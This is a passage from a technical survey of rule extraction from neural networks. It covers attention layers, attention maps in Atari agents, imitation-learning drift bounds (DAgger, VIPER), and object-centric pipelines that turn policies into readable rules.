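where $q_t = W_Q x_t$ is the query, $k_i = W_K x_i$ the key and $v_i = W_V x_i$ the value. The product $q_t \cdot k_i$ is called the score. The fraction on the right is the softmax function, which turns the scores into attention weights: positive numbers that add up to 1. Training fixes the three matrices, but the attention weights change with the input. Most networks run several copies of this calculation, called heads, side by side.

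Suppose there are three positions, each holding a single number, and all three matrices equal 1. The table shows the output at position 1 for three different inputs:

| Input | Scores | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 1, 2, 0 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 1.58 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 2.58 |
| −1, 2, 0 | 1, −2, 0 | 0.71, 0.04, 0.26 | −0.64 |

Position 2 holds the number 2 in every row, yet its weight ranges from 0.67 to 0.04. It drops in the second row because position 3 now has a higher score, and in the third because the query has changed sign.

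### Why the earlier methods don't carry over

Towell and Shavlik's method turns a unit's weights into an M-of-N rule. Here it would need the weight of position 2, which has no single value. The three matrices are fixed, but the layer uses them to compare positions, and how much each position counts depends on the result.

The conditions are also no longer linear, because the score multiplies one part of the input by another. In the example, position 2 gets at least twice the weight of position 3 when

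$$x_1(x_2 - x_3) \ge \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

If $x_1$ is 1, then $x_2$ has to exceed $x_3$ by 0.69. If $x_1$ is 0.5, the gap has to be 1.39, and if $x_1$ is −1, $x_2$ has to be below $x_3$ by 0.69. This boundary is curved, so no test on a weighted sum of the inputs can reproduce it. The tests in the exact tree for the Atari network were weighted sums, although extremely long ones.

In a real layer with 768 numbers at each position, a common size, one attention score can combine 589,824 products of pairs. Stacking layers also raises the degree of the polynomial. Even without the softmax, each output multiplies a query, a key and a value, so it is a cubic polynomial in the layer's input. Twelve such layers could produce a polynomial of degree $3^{12}$, or 531,441.

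The softmax is also smooth, so no finite decision tree can reproduce it exactly. Towell and Shavlik dealt with the smooth logistic function by making it steeper. Multiplying the scores in the first row of the table by five does the same to the softmax. Position 2 then gets a weight of 0.993, and the layer nearly selects a single position. But the output changes from 1.58 to 1.99, so the steeper layer approximates the original poorly, and the tests that determine which position it selects still contain products.

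An attention weight is also never exactly zero, so every position contributes something to every output. A rule that includes only a few positions is therefore approximate, whereas a rule can leave out a ReLU unit that is off without any error.

ECLAIRE avoids these problems because it fits trees to recorded activations and never reads the weights, so in principle it could run on an attention network as it is. Its rules would still need conditions that a person can understand, and image patches don't provide them. A vision transformer, the standard image network built from attention layers, cuts the image into square patches, often 16×16 pixels, and treats each patch as a position. A condition on "patch 23" is no more meaningful than one on a pixel's coordinates, because a ball can be in any patch or lie across the border between two.

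With attention, a position also soon stops representing only its own part of the image. A unit in the third layer of the Atari network still depends on only 36×36 pixels, whereas after one attention layer, patch 23 can contain information from anywhere in the image. Padalkar and Gupta see this as the main reason rule extraction has rarely been applied to vision transformers. ERIC and NeSyFOLD could build on filters that each respond to a local pattern, but attention heads offer no obvious counterpart to these filters.

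### Rules for attention in a language model

The most direct attempt to write an attention layer as rules comes from language models, where the positions hold words. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied the 2019 language model GPT-2 small. They left the model unchanged and added sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a vector of activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. They used an existing autoencoder with 24,576 features for the input and trained a new one with 2,048 features for each attention head's output.

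Two scores replace the missing fixed weight, and both can be computed from the matrices alone. A feature's value score measures how much it raises a given output feature when it receives attention. The attention score of a pair of features measures how strongly one feature, in the query, increases the attention given to the other, in the key. If both scores are positive, the result is a rule of the form "IF the key feature appeared earlier AND the query feature is present now THEN the output feature is on". One such rule covers the word "If" followed later by "then". The rule can use AND in place of the product in the attention score because feature activations are never negative, so the product of two is positive only when both features are on.

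Each output feature has about 604 million possible pairs of key and query features. Friedman and colleagues narrowed these down by taking the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They then ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by their scores or by their measured effect on a small set of examples.

About 100 of these rules, joined by OR, were enough to describe a majority of the features well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules fit them less closely. Fidelity here means how well the rules predict whether a feature is on or off. The test was fairly lenient, because half the examples were the ones that activated the feature most strongly and the other half were random text that didn't activate it at all. Random text seldom contains near misses, so a rule set that matches too often can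 still do well, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge.

They also found rules that people would probably miss by reading examples. One feature turns on at the end of web addresses, after "://" and then "com", but stays off if the address contains "twitter". "Twitter" has a value score of just −0.007, so it hardly lowers the feature directly. But it has a higher attention score than "://", so it reduces the weight on "://", just as position 3 reduced the weight on position 2 in the numerical example. Such rules, called absence rules, arise because attention weights must add up to 1.

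To check them, Friedman and colleagues put a distracting word in front of texts that activated a feature. Activation fell, and kept falling with each extra copy of the word, up to four. It is less clear how common such features are, because the paper's figures range from over a quarter to a majority. A few other features depended on counts, such as one that became more active the more often "games" appeared.

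These rules describe single features, and nobody has chained them to predict the model's next word. The conditions are words in the first layer, but in later layers they are features that someone still has to interpret. The rules also leave out the dense layers in between. For a game policy, even the first layer's conditions would be features of image patches. A rule such as "IF the ball feature is on in some patch AND the paddle feature is on in this one" would also have the same weakness as one-bit filters, unless the features recorded where the ball and paddle were.

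### Rules on top of a vision transformer

Padalkar and Gupta's system, NeSyViT, avoids the attention layers. It leaves all twelve blocks of a vision transformer in place and produces rules only for the final step, which turns a summary of the image into a class.

To make this possible, they replaced the network's classification layer with a layer of 128 units whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, and trained the network with three penalties. The first pulls the outputs for images of the same class together and pushes the outputs for different classes apart. The second pushes each output towards 0 or 1, so that rounding it later loses little information. The third keeps most outputs near 0 for any image. After training, they rounded the outputs and gave them to FOLD-SE-M, the rule learner that NeSyFOLD also uses.

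| Task | Plain transformer | Rules | Number of rules | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 99% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 5 kinds of room | 90% | 98% | 5 | 5 |
| 10 kinds of room | 76% | 94% | 10 | 14 |
| 43 traffic signs | 99% | 98% | 43 | 51 |

The percentages are accuracy on test images, averaged over five runs. These rule sets are much shorter than NeSyFOLD's shortest ones for the same tasks, which had 12, 30, 65 and 99 conditions. Most are also more accurate than the plain transformer.

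That higher accuracy counts against the rules as an explanation of the plain transformer. With ten kinds of room, the rules are right 18 percentage points more often than the transformer, so they must give a different answer on at least 18% of the images, and their fidelity to it can't exceed 82%. Padalkar and Gupta don't report fidelity. They present the rules as part of a new classifier, and the rules are exact for that classifier because they make its final decision.

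It is less clear how much a reader learns from these rules. There is almost exactly one rule per class, and the training encourages each unit to respond mainly to images of one class, so a condition may mean little more than "the network classified this image as a kitchen". The rule set for bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens, for example, is 99% accurate and has three rules that test three units. One unit responds to beds, but the other two respond to a mixture of things, although the labelling program gave them names such as "refrigerator". Padalkar and Gupta accept that some labels are misleading, and attribute this to a labelling method designed for convolutional filters.

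Two related systems, VisionLogic and ViT-NeT, also work at the output end of the network, as NeSyViT does. VisionLogic turns units in an image network's last dense layer into conditions and checks their meaning with causal tests. ViT-NeT adds a tree that sorts images step by step.

### Attention maps as explanations of agents

Researchers who use attention in game-playing agents mostly build it into the policy and present the attention weights, drawn as bright areas over the screen, as the explanation.

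*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) introduces an agent that has to pass everything it sees through attention. Convolutional layers turn the screen into a grid of 27×20 cells, each with a key, a value and a code for its location. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory from step to step, produces four queries. Each query produces one attention map and returns a weighted sum over the cells, which is 184 numbers long. The part of the network that chooses the action therefore receives 736 numbers about the screen, whereas the grid holds tens of thousands.

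The queries come from the agent's memory of earlier steps, not from the current frame. This helped the agent play, as scores fell in six of the seven games tested when the queries were fixed. It also means the same screen can produce different attention maps, depending on what came before.

Mott and colleagues trained the agent on 57 Atari games and compared it with a network without attention. Scores are relative to a human player, with random play at 0% and the human at 100%:

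| Game | Without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 8.5% | 546.5% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 195.9% | 442.8% |
| Pong | 118.1% | 118.1% |
| Breakout | 2,963.5% | 2,284.2% |
| Chopper Command | 5,885.2% | 12.3% |
| Median of 57 games | 284.5% | 407.1% |

Attention cost nothing on the median, but in a few games, such as Chopper Command, the agent with attention barely learned to play.

The maps usually picked out the player, the enemies and the score. In Ms. Pac-Man, bright areas ran along the paths ahead of the player, where the agent was apparently checking for ghosts. In Space Invaders, two bright spots, which Mott and colleagues call trip-wires, stayed on either side of the ship. When a bullet crossed one, the ship moved the other way.

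In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020), Tang, Nguyen and Ha describe a more radical design, an agent that discards most of the image and acts on only a few selected patches. Ordinary training requires a network that responds smoothly to small changes in its weights, and a hard choice between patches prevents this, so they used an evolutionary search, which has no such requirement. The agent has fewer than 4,000 parameters. It averaged 914 points over 100 runs of a car racing task, where a score above 900 counts as solving the task, and 1,125 in a task based on the shooting game Doom, where the threshold is 750.

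In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Extraction in Complex Visual Environments*, Manchin (2022) put attention inside the convolutional layers so that the network could relate distant parts of the screen before the dense layer. This improved scores in half of the games he tested. The earlier attention agents he reviewed had similarly mixed results. One improved on its baseline in two of five games, and another, trained to look where human players look, did so in two of eight. Manchin also extracted rules from his agents, but defined them over stretches of play instead of single frames.

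### Maps that miss the object

Attention maps can highlight the wrong part of the screen. The attention layer works on a coarse grid, which is stretched over the screen to draw the map. In the standard Atari network, the last convolutional layer has a 7×7 grid, so each stretched cell covers 12×12 pixels of the 84×84 screen. But the top-left cell draws on the first 36×36 pixels. If it responds to a ball 30 pixels from the left edge, the bright square still appears within the first 12.

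Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, worked out the size of this error. For a convolution with windows $L$ pixels wide that moves $S$ pixels at a time across an image of width $W$, their formula is equivalent to

$$D = mS(1 - r) + l\left(1 - \frac{S}{L}\,r\right), \qquad r = \frac{W}{W + S - L}$$

Here $m$ is the cell's column, counted from 0, and $l$ is the object's distance from the left edge of the window. Treating the Atari network's three layers as a single convolution gives $L = 36$, $S = 8$ and $r = 1.5$. The ball at pixel 30 is then displaced by 20 pixels, almost a quarter of the screen. If the windows don't overlap, $S$ equals $L$, $r$ is 1 and the error disappears.

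Their Interpretable Feature Extractor therefore starts with non-overlapping convolutions and computes a single attention map from them. It multiplies the features by the map, then passes them to ordinary overlapping layers, which learn more efficiently. Across 57 Atari games, the agent's two summary scores were 944% and 157% of human level with the extractor, and 922% and 140% without it. The paper calls the larger figure the median and the smaller one the mean, but it probably swaps the labels. With non-overlapping layers alone, the scores fell to 896% and 134%. On six games, the full version had a median of 1,550%, compared with 1,513% for Mott and colleagues' agent.

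The new maps line up with the ball in Pong and the cars in Enduro, while a version with overlapping windows produced blurred and shifted maps. Pham and Cangelosi also found shifts in the earlier agent's maps. In Space Invaders, one head's bright areas were above and to the left of the enemies, and another's were below and to the left. They judged all this by eye and point out that there is no standard test of interpretability.

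### Does a bright area show what caused the action?

An attention map can highlight the right part of an image and still mislead about what caused the policy's action. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights need not show what produced a network's output. For example, if three positions have the values 1, 2 and 3, putting all the weight on the middle one gives an output of 2. Splitting the weight equally between the outer two also gives 2, so two maps with no highlighted positions in common can lead to the same output. A position's brightness on the map also shows only its weight, while its contribution to the output is its weight times its value. A position with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 1 contributes 0.9, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 20 contributes 2.

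In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that finding other weights that would give the same output for one input doesn't show that a trained network could produce those weights, since it learns its weights and values together. They also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether an explanation has to be the only correct account or just a plausible one. Both papers studied networks that process text. Sawant and Krejčí caution that attention maps in general show where information may flow, but not always what the information is or whether the output depends on it.

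Researchers can change an agent's attention weights or the screen and see how its play changes. Mott and colleagues did both. In one test, they set every attention weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero and rescaled the rest. Scores in Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Space Invaders didn't get worse. This is good evidence that the agent doesn't depend on information from the low-weight areas. It doesn't show that every higher-weight area matters, and the agent may have reached similar scores through different actions.

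The test also doesn't show what information a bright cell contains. The agent's convolutional layers include a recurrent one, which can pass information from each cell to its neighbours at every time step. After a dozen or so steps, a cell near the middle could hold information from anywhere on the screen. Nobody seems to have measured how much this happens in practice.

In another test, Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into the Seaquest screen at a place and time where fish never appear. The agent's attention moved to the fish, and the agent approached it, fired and turned away. Because the fish existed only in the image, the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again. The fish clearly caused the behaviour, but an agent without attention might have reacted the same way, so the test shows little about the part the attention weights played.

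They also used a saliency method, blurring one small area of the screen at a time and measuring how much the agent's output changed. In a Ms. Pac-Man example, the areas where blurring changed the output most matched the attention maps well. One attention head corresponded to the choice of action and another to the estimate of future reward. Of the three tests, this comes closest to checking whether the bright areas of an attention map affect the agent's output, but a single example can't show how often the two kinds of map agree.

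Tang, Nguyen and Ha's agent needs such tests less, because a discarded patch can affect the action only by changing which patches the agent selects. They report that the agent kept working when they altered irrelevant parts of the scene, while conventional agents failed. Pham and Cangelosi report no test of this kind, so although their sharper maps are easier to read, they may be no more reliable as evidence of what causes the agent's actions.

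Even an accurate attention map doesn't provide a rule. In Space Invaders, the map marks a spot next to the ship, but people who watched the game supplied the condition (a bullet crosses the spot) and the action (move the other way). Pasting bullets into the image on and off that spot, as with the fish, would test whether the rule holds, but Mott and colleagues' only evidence for trip-wires is observation.

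## Why is a policy harder to replace with rules than a classifier?

When ERIC or NeSyFOLD misclassifies a photograph, the mistake doesn't affect the next photograph. But when rules play Pong in place of the network, a wrong move changes where the paddle is in the next frame. If the extraction data contains nothing like that frame, the rules are more likely to choose wrongly again, which takes the game further from the network's usual play. Rules that match the network on 99% of recorded frames can therefore play much worse than the network does.

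### How fast do errors add up?

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bounds. They count costs instead of rewards, and each step costs between 0 and 1. In plain imitation, also known as behaviour cloning, one records the network's play and fits rules to it. If the rules disagree with the network on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that the network visits, then over an episode of $T$ steps

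$$J(\text{rules}) \le J(\text{network}) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost. The square appears because the rules have up to $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. Fidelity on recorded play is $1-\epsilon$, so this bound shows how much a fidelity figure guarantees about return.

Errors really can grow this fast. Suppose a program writes a sequence of 0s and 1s and works out each digit from the one before. After one slip, every digit is wrong until a second slip happens to correct the sequence. A formula that Ross and colleagues take from earlier work by Kääriäinen fits this case. It gives the expected number of wrong digits as

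$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

With one slip per hundred steps, the numbers are:

| Steps | Errors if slips had no after-effects | Errors in the example | $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 | 10,000 |

The total loss over a 100-step episode can't exceed 100, so for episodes of that length or longer, the bound guarantees nothing about how well rules with 99% fidelity on recorded frames will play. At 15 decisions a second, 100 steps is less than seven seconds of Atari play. This is a worst case, and in many games small mistakes can be corrected. For example, a paddle that is slightly too low can often move back in time.

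### Collecting data from the rules' own play

DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross and colleagues introduced in the same paper, trains the imitator on the states it reaches itself:

1. Let the network play, record its states and actions, and fit rules to them.
2. Let the rules play, and record which action the network would have taken in each state they reach.
3. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and fit new rules.
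4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the rules that perform best in validation.

If rules disagree with the network on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that the rules themselves visit, the bound becomes

$$J(\text{rules}) \le J(\text{network}) + uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the network takes over immediately afterwards. With one disagreement per hundred steps, 1,000 steps and $u = 5$, the extra cost is at most 50.

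The bound grows in proportion to $T$ only if $u$ stays small, which happens when the network can recover from a wrong move within a few steps. If one wrong move can lose the rest of the game, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before.

DAgger's guarantee also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$, and the function that measures disagreement to be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere and has a single lowest point. The $\epsilon$ in the guarantee is the lowest error that any one rule set of the chosen kind could reach on all the collected states. If the rules are too simple to imitate the network on those states, more data won't help. Decision trees don't meet the convexity condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, though DAgger is still a sensible procedure to use.

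DAgger seems to work in practice. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found that it produced better policies than plain imitation on both simple control tasks and simulated robots. It only partly answers Logemann and Veith's objection that trees fitted to samples reflect only the situations an agent has met, because it adds only the situations that the rules get into.

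### Which disagreements matter?

Some disagreements between the rules and the policy have little effect on return. In *Sample-based Rule Extraction for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues fitted a three-level tree to a network that had learned Mountain Car. The tree pushed left whenever the car was moving left, except when the car was far up the left slope and moving slowly, where it copied the network and applied no force. Removing this exception made the tree much simpler, and it then averaged a return of −105, compared with −101 for the network. The difference is small given the standard deviations of 6 and 10, respectively.

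*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) constructs an example of the opposite problem, where a single disagreement with the network is enough to make the rules fail. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor with, say, nine cells on either side. A side exit near the left end gives a reward of 30, and the right end gives 29.5. The network walks left and takes the exit.

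A policy that always goes left matches the network on nine of its ten moves, but it walks past the exit and gets a return of zero. One that always goes right gets a return of 29.5, even though it matches the network on only one of its ten moves. As the corridor gets longer, the left-going policy's fidelity approaches 100%, but its return stays at zero.

Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) found in *ORCAID* that rules with a smaller error against the network did not always earn a higher return, which they attributed to drift. Rules that ECLAIRE extracted from Atari agents also earned a lower return than the agents themselves.

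### VIPER: more weight on costly mistakes

VIPER, the method that Bastani and colleagues proposed, combines DAgger with the network's action values. It gives each state $s$ the weight

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of following the network from that state and $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ first. The weight is the loss from choosing the worst possible action.

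Suppose the ball in Pong is far away and the three actions have values of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78. The frame's weight is the gap between the highest and lowest values, 0.02. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the values might be 0.80, −0.60 and −0.70, which gives a weight of 1.5. VIPER then draws the second frame 75 times as often as the first.

The full procedure is:

1. Let the network play $M$ games and record each state with the network's action.
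2. Add the records to a pool of all the data so far.
3. Draw a training set from the pool, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit an ordinary decision tree to this training set.
5. Let the tree play $M$ games, label the states it reaches with the network's actions, and return to step 2.
6. After $N$ rounds, keep the best tree.

For networks that output action probabilities instead of values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability in place of $Q$. They also prove a bound for weighted DAgger that doesn't contain $u$, since the weights already account for how much reward a mistake loses. The proof doesn't cover decision trees, so VIPER has no such guarantee.

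On Atari Pong, with 80 rounds of ten games each, VIPER found a tree with 769 nodes that scored 21.0, the maximum, which the network also scored. DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for that score. For a score of 20, VIPER's tree had 127 nodes and DAgger's had 3,459, so most of the nodes in VIPER's larger tree went towards winning the last point.

The Pong tree's inputs were the position and velocity of the ball and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the player's paddle. Bastani and colleagues call this a seven-dimensional state, although their list has eight entries. They extracted these numbers from the images, and only the network that supplied the labels worked from the images directly. The result therefore shows that a tree over object measurements can imitate an image-based network, but it provides no evidence that rules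 over pixels could.

Even with named inputs, a tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, and so 385 rules. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* argues that one can always look up the rule behind a particular action in such a tree, but a person can't work through a deep tree unaided. Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER mainly to produce policies that a program can verify, rather than ones that a person can read.

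Verification also showed that a tree with a perfect average return can still fail where the original network doesn't. In a simplified Pong with five inputs, a tree with 31 nodes scored the maximum of 250, averaged over 50 games. A logic solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball, though the original network didn't fail from there. Adding one node fixed the problem, and the solver confirmed that the corrected tree never loses.

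### Rules that allow several good actions

VIPER weights each state only by the gap in value between its best and worst actions. If up and stay are both worth 0.80 and down is worth −0.70, the weight is 1.5, so the tree is trained heavily to separate up from stay, although either would do.

Coppens and colleagues avoid this in the method that produced the readable Mario rules by labeling each state with a set of actions instead of one. Their training algorithm gives nearly equal probabilities to actions of similar quality, so close probabilities show which actions belong in the set. The rule learner can then use whichever action in the set leads to the simplest rules.

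They adapted CN2, an algorithm that finds one rule at a time, removes the examples it covers and continues with the rest. CN2 looks for rules that cover many examples and are unusually accurate on them. The adapted score is

$$\frac{\hat{E}}{E}\left(\frac{\hat{P}}{\hat{E}} - \frac{P}{E}\right)$$

where $E$ is the number of examples and $P$ is the number for which the rule's action is acceptable. The versions with hats count only the examples that the rule covers.

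A 20×20 grid illustrates the benefit. The agent has to reach the top right corner and avoid some mud near the centre. In most cells, up and right are equally good. If each cell has only one label, chosen at random from its best actions, the labels vary arbitrarily from cell to cell and take many rules to describe. In a block of ten cells where six allow both moves and four allow only up, the rule "go up" would match about seven labels. If each cell is instead labelled with the set of all its best actions, the same rule is correct in all ten.

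In a second stage, Coppens and colleagues run the rules in the game and refine them where this improves the return, even if other errors remain. VIPER uses the network's estimates to identify important states, whereas here they measure the effect of the rules directly.

### When the network outputs values or has a memory

Engelhardt and colleagues point out that DeepRED can't directly convert a network that outputs action values, such as the standard Atari network, into rules for actions. In their view, one would first have to train a second network to output the actions, but the rules would then describe the second network's internal workings.

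Black-box methods and ECLAIRE don't need this extra network because they can use the highest-valued action as the label. But they lose the action values that VIPER uses to compute its weights.

Memory is a more basic obstacle. Suppose an agent sees an arrow at the start of a corridor and has to turn in that direction at the far end, where the screen looks the same whichever arrow it saw. If both arrows are equally common, rules that test only the current frame can't give the correct turn more than half the time. A recurrent policy can solve the task because it carries information forward from earlier frames. Mott and colleagues' attention agent has this kind of memory.

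Rules could also test the memory, but it consists of unnamed hidden units. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues exclude policies with such memory and cite work by Koul, Fern and Greydanus, who represent recurrent policies as machines with a finite number of memory states. In a simple case, one named input may be enough. Engelhardt and colleagues' handwritten CartPole policy reverses its previous push when the pole is nearly upright and steady, so they added the previous action to the four usual inputs. The standard Atari network doesn't have this problem because its only memory is the stack of four frames in its input.

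### Rule extraction in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods do well when the state is a short list of named numbers, but the kind of output the task requires also matters. Engelhardt and colleagues matched a CartPole network, which has four inputs, with a three-level tree. On Pendulum, which has only three inputs, the network averaged a score of −154 and no tree of readable depth came close. Pendulum requires a finely adjusted turning force, but each leaf of an ordinary tree outputs one fixed number.

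ORCAID, the method of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, addresses this by giving each rule a linear formula for the action. The rules' conditions test weighted sums of the inputs. On a continuous-control version of Mountain Car, ORCAID produced two rules that performed as well as the network. One sets the force to $0.8x + 0.4$ and the other to $0.6x - 0.5v - 0.9$, where $x$ and $v$ are the car's rescaled position and velocity. Three weighted sums determine which rule applies.

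ORCAID was tested on nine control tasks with up to 17 inputs and six outputs, using DAgger to limit drift. Its rules earned at least as much return as the alternatives on every task except Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, where the shortfall was within the margin of error. Ordinary decision trees and RuleFit, another rule learner, sometimes earned less than 75% of the network's return. Six language models mostly rated ORCAID's rules as easier to interpret than its competitors', but no people were asked to rate them.

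The rules also revealed weaknesses in the networks. For example, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirrored a rule from left to right and made the network follow it in the mirrored situation. This raised the return by up to 5% on a double-pendulum balancing task, which suggests that the network hadn't fully learned the symmetry.

Another method, from July 2026, rewrites a policy as an ordered list of rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. It then edits the program and keeps an edit only if the return rises. In a key-and-door puzzle with 16,944 reachable states, the program achieved the best possible return in every run. It matched the network on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum with six inputs, using eleven rules, and reached about 97% of the network's return on CartPole. On LunarLander, with eight inputs, it recovered only part of the return. Each condition compares one input with a threshold,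 so the number of rules needed for a diagonal boundary can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. That growth would make the method unworkable on an input of 28,224 pixel values.

*Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns a set of weighted rules for each action directly from experience, without a network. An action's value is the sum of the weights of the rules that apply. The rules are the policy, so they don't have to be faithful to a network, but the method can't explain a policy that already exists.

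Kohler and colleagues made the broadest comparison, distilling existing networks into about 40,000 small policies, including trees, weighted sums and small neural networks. They translated policies into plain Python without loops or array operations, then used running time and file size as proxies for how hard they would be for a person to follow. Trees tended to do best on Atari and small neural networks on the simple control tasks.

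| Method | Tasks | What the rules or programs read | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | Atari Pong | 7 or 8 object measurements | 21.0, same as the network |
| VIPER | Half Cheetah | 17 sensor values | 4,014, network 4,189 |
| ORCAID | 9 control tasks | Up to 17 named values | Close to the network on most tasks |
| Prolog programs | Acrobot, CartPole, LunarLander | 4 to 8 named values | Equal, about 97%, partial |
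| Yang and colleagues | 7 classic tasks | Low-dimensional states | Equal to or above standard networks |
| Kohler and colleagues | Simple control | Low-dimensional states | Almost always equal to the network |
| Kohler and colleagues | Simulated robots, Atari | Sensor values, object lists | Below the network on average |

None of these methods applied its rules to raw images. Both Atari results in the table come from rules or programs that received objects instead of pixels. DAgger doesn't require named inputs, and Ross and colleagues used it to train programs that steered a racing car and played Super Mario Bros. from image features. It can supply better training examples for rules about pixels, but the conditions in those rules would be as hard to interpret as before.

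## Does turning the image into objects first make rule extraction work?

VIPER's decision tree for Pong matched the network's score, but other code had already extracted the positions of the ball and paddle from the screen. A complete system would have to find these objects itself. If it can find them reliably, its rules can test whether the ball is higher than the paddle instead of testing pixel values.

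Such a system has four stages. It detects the objects in recent frames, computes relations between them such as distance and speed, trains a policy network on the resulting numbers, and extracts rules from that network. Once it is finished, each decision follows the path

$$\text{frames} \;\to\; \text{objects} \;\to\; \text{relations} \;\to\; \text{action}$$

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) developed this design in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* and called the agents SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. In a concept bottleneck, all information must pass through a set of quantities that people can name before it reaches the output. SCoBots have two bottlenecks, the list of objects and the list of relations.

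Suppose the ball in Pong is 90 pixels from the left of the screen and 100 from the top, and one step earlier it was at 86 and 98. Its velocity is 4 pixels right and 2 down per step. If the player's paddle is at 140 and 120, the ball is 20 pixels higher than the paddle, and a rule could use that difference to move the paddle up. People can also add their own relations, such as one that extends the ball's path in a straight line. On that path, the ball would reach the paddle's column after 12.5 steps, 125 pixels from the top, so the paddle should move down 5 pixels instead.

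Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots on nine Atari games and used VIPER to turn each policy network into a decision tree. The trees scored at least as well as image-based networks on all nine games and slightly better on five. But people helped by removing the concepts they considered irrelevant to each game and by adding rewards in some games where the usual ones were misleading or came too late. The objects also came almost without error from OCAtari, a program that reads them from the game's memory instead of the screen.

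To imitate a real detector's errors, the researchers hid 5% of the objects and shifted the rest at random, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction. Agents still learned comparable policies on every game except Kangaroo. But these agents chose actions with neural networks, so the test doesn't show how well trees cope with the same errors.

Trees depended much more than neural networks on the relations between objects. When given only the objects' own properties, trees did worse on six games, while neural networks did significantly worse on only one. A tree that tests one number at a time can't subtract one coordinate from another, which a neural network can do internally.

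### Learning to find the objects

Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting replaced OCAtari with a detector that learns from screen images, in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*. Their system, DINSA, is the fullest test of the approach because it goes all the way from pixels to IF-THEN rules:

1. SPACE, a network that learns by compressing images and reconstructing them, encodes objects separately from the background. For each object it outputs a bounding box and a code that describes the object's appearance.
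2. Two extra penalties guide SPACE during training, a scheme called motion and object continuity (MOC). One uses moving pixels to teach SPACE where the objects are. The other pulls together the codes of the same object in successive frames and pushes apart the codes of different objects.
3. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the codes into groups, such as balls and paddles.
4. A tracker matches each object to the nearest one in the previous frame, which makes it possible to compute speed.
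5. Simple formulas turn the objects into a fixed list of relations.
6. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a policy network on this list. The network has one or two hidden layers of 64 units.
7. ECLAIRE extracts rules from 50,000 examples of the network's play. The network takes a random action a quarter of the time so that the examples are more varied.

At this point, rule extraction with ECLAIRE is easier than it would be on the standard Atari network, because it works on at most 128 hidden units instead of 21,632 and its inputs have names.

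The detector doesn't need labelled images, but OCAtari supplied the number of object types in each game and the names for the groups. Moving pixels were identified by comparing each frame with a picture of the empty background, which is easy to get in these games but might not be elsewhere. An object also has to appear in the training images, which came from random play. If a game has later stages that random play never reaches, someone would need a trained agent to collect images of them.

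An error at one stage can affect every later stage. The tracker can confuse objects that overlap for several frames. If the detector misses the ball, every relation involving the ball becomes zero. A vertical distance of zero normally means the ball is level with the paddle, so a rule that tests only this number gives the same result in both cases.

Grandien and colleagues checked the detector against the true objects in three games. It did best on Boxing and slightly worse on Pong, where it often missed the ball. On Skiing, it correctly detected only about four of every five objects on average and classified many trees as the player. They trained policies for Pong and Boxing but not for Skiing, because its main reward arrives at the end of the run, which makes the game hard to learn even with perfect object positions.

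### How much detection and extraction cost

For each game, Grandien and colleagues tried networks with one and two hidden layers. They also compared using the full list of relations with using only those that people judged relevant. The table gives average scores, with OCAtari supplying the true objects. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and the maximum Boxing score is 100.

| Game | Relations | Hidden layers | Network, true objects | Rules, true objects | Network, detected objects | Rules, detected objects |
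|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Selected | 2 | 19.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| Pong | Selected | 1 | 14.6 | 10.6 | −1.0 | −3.8 |
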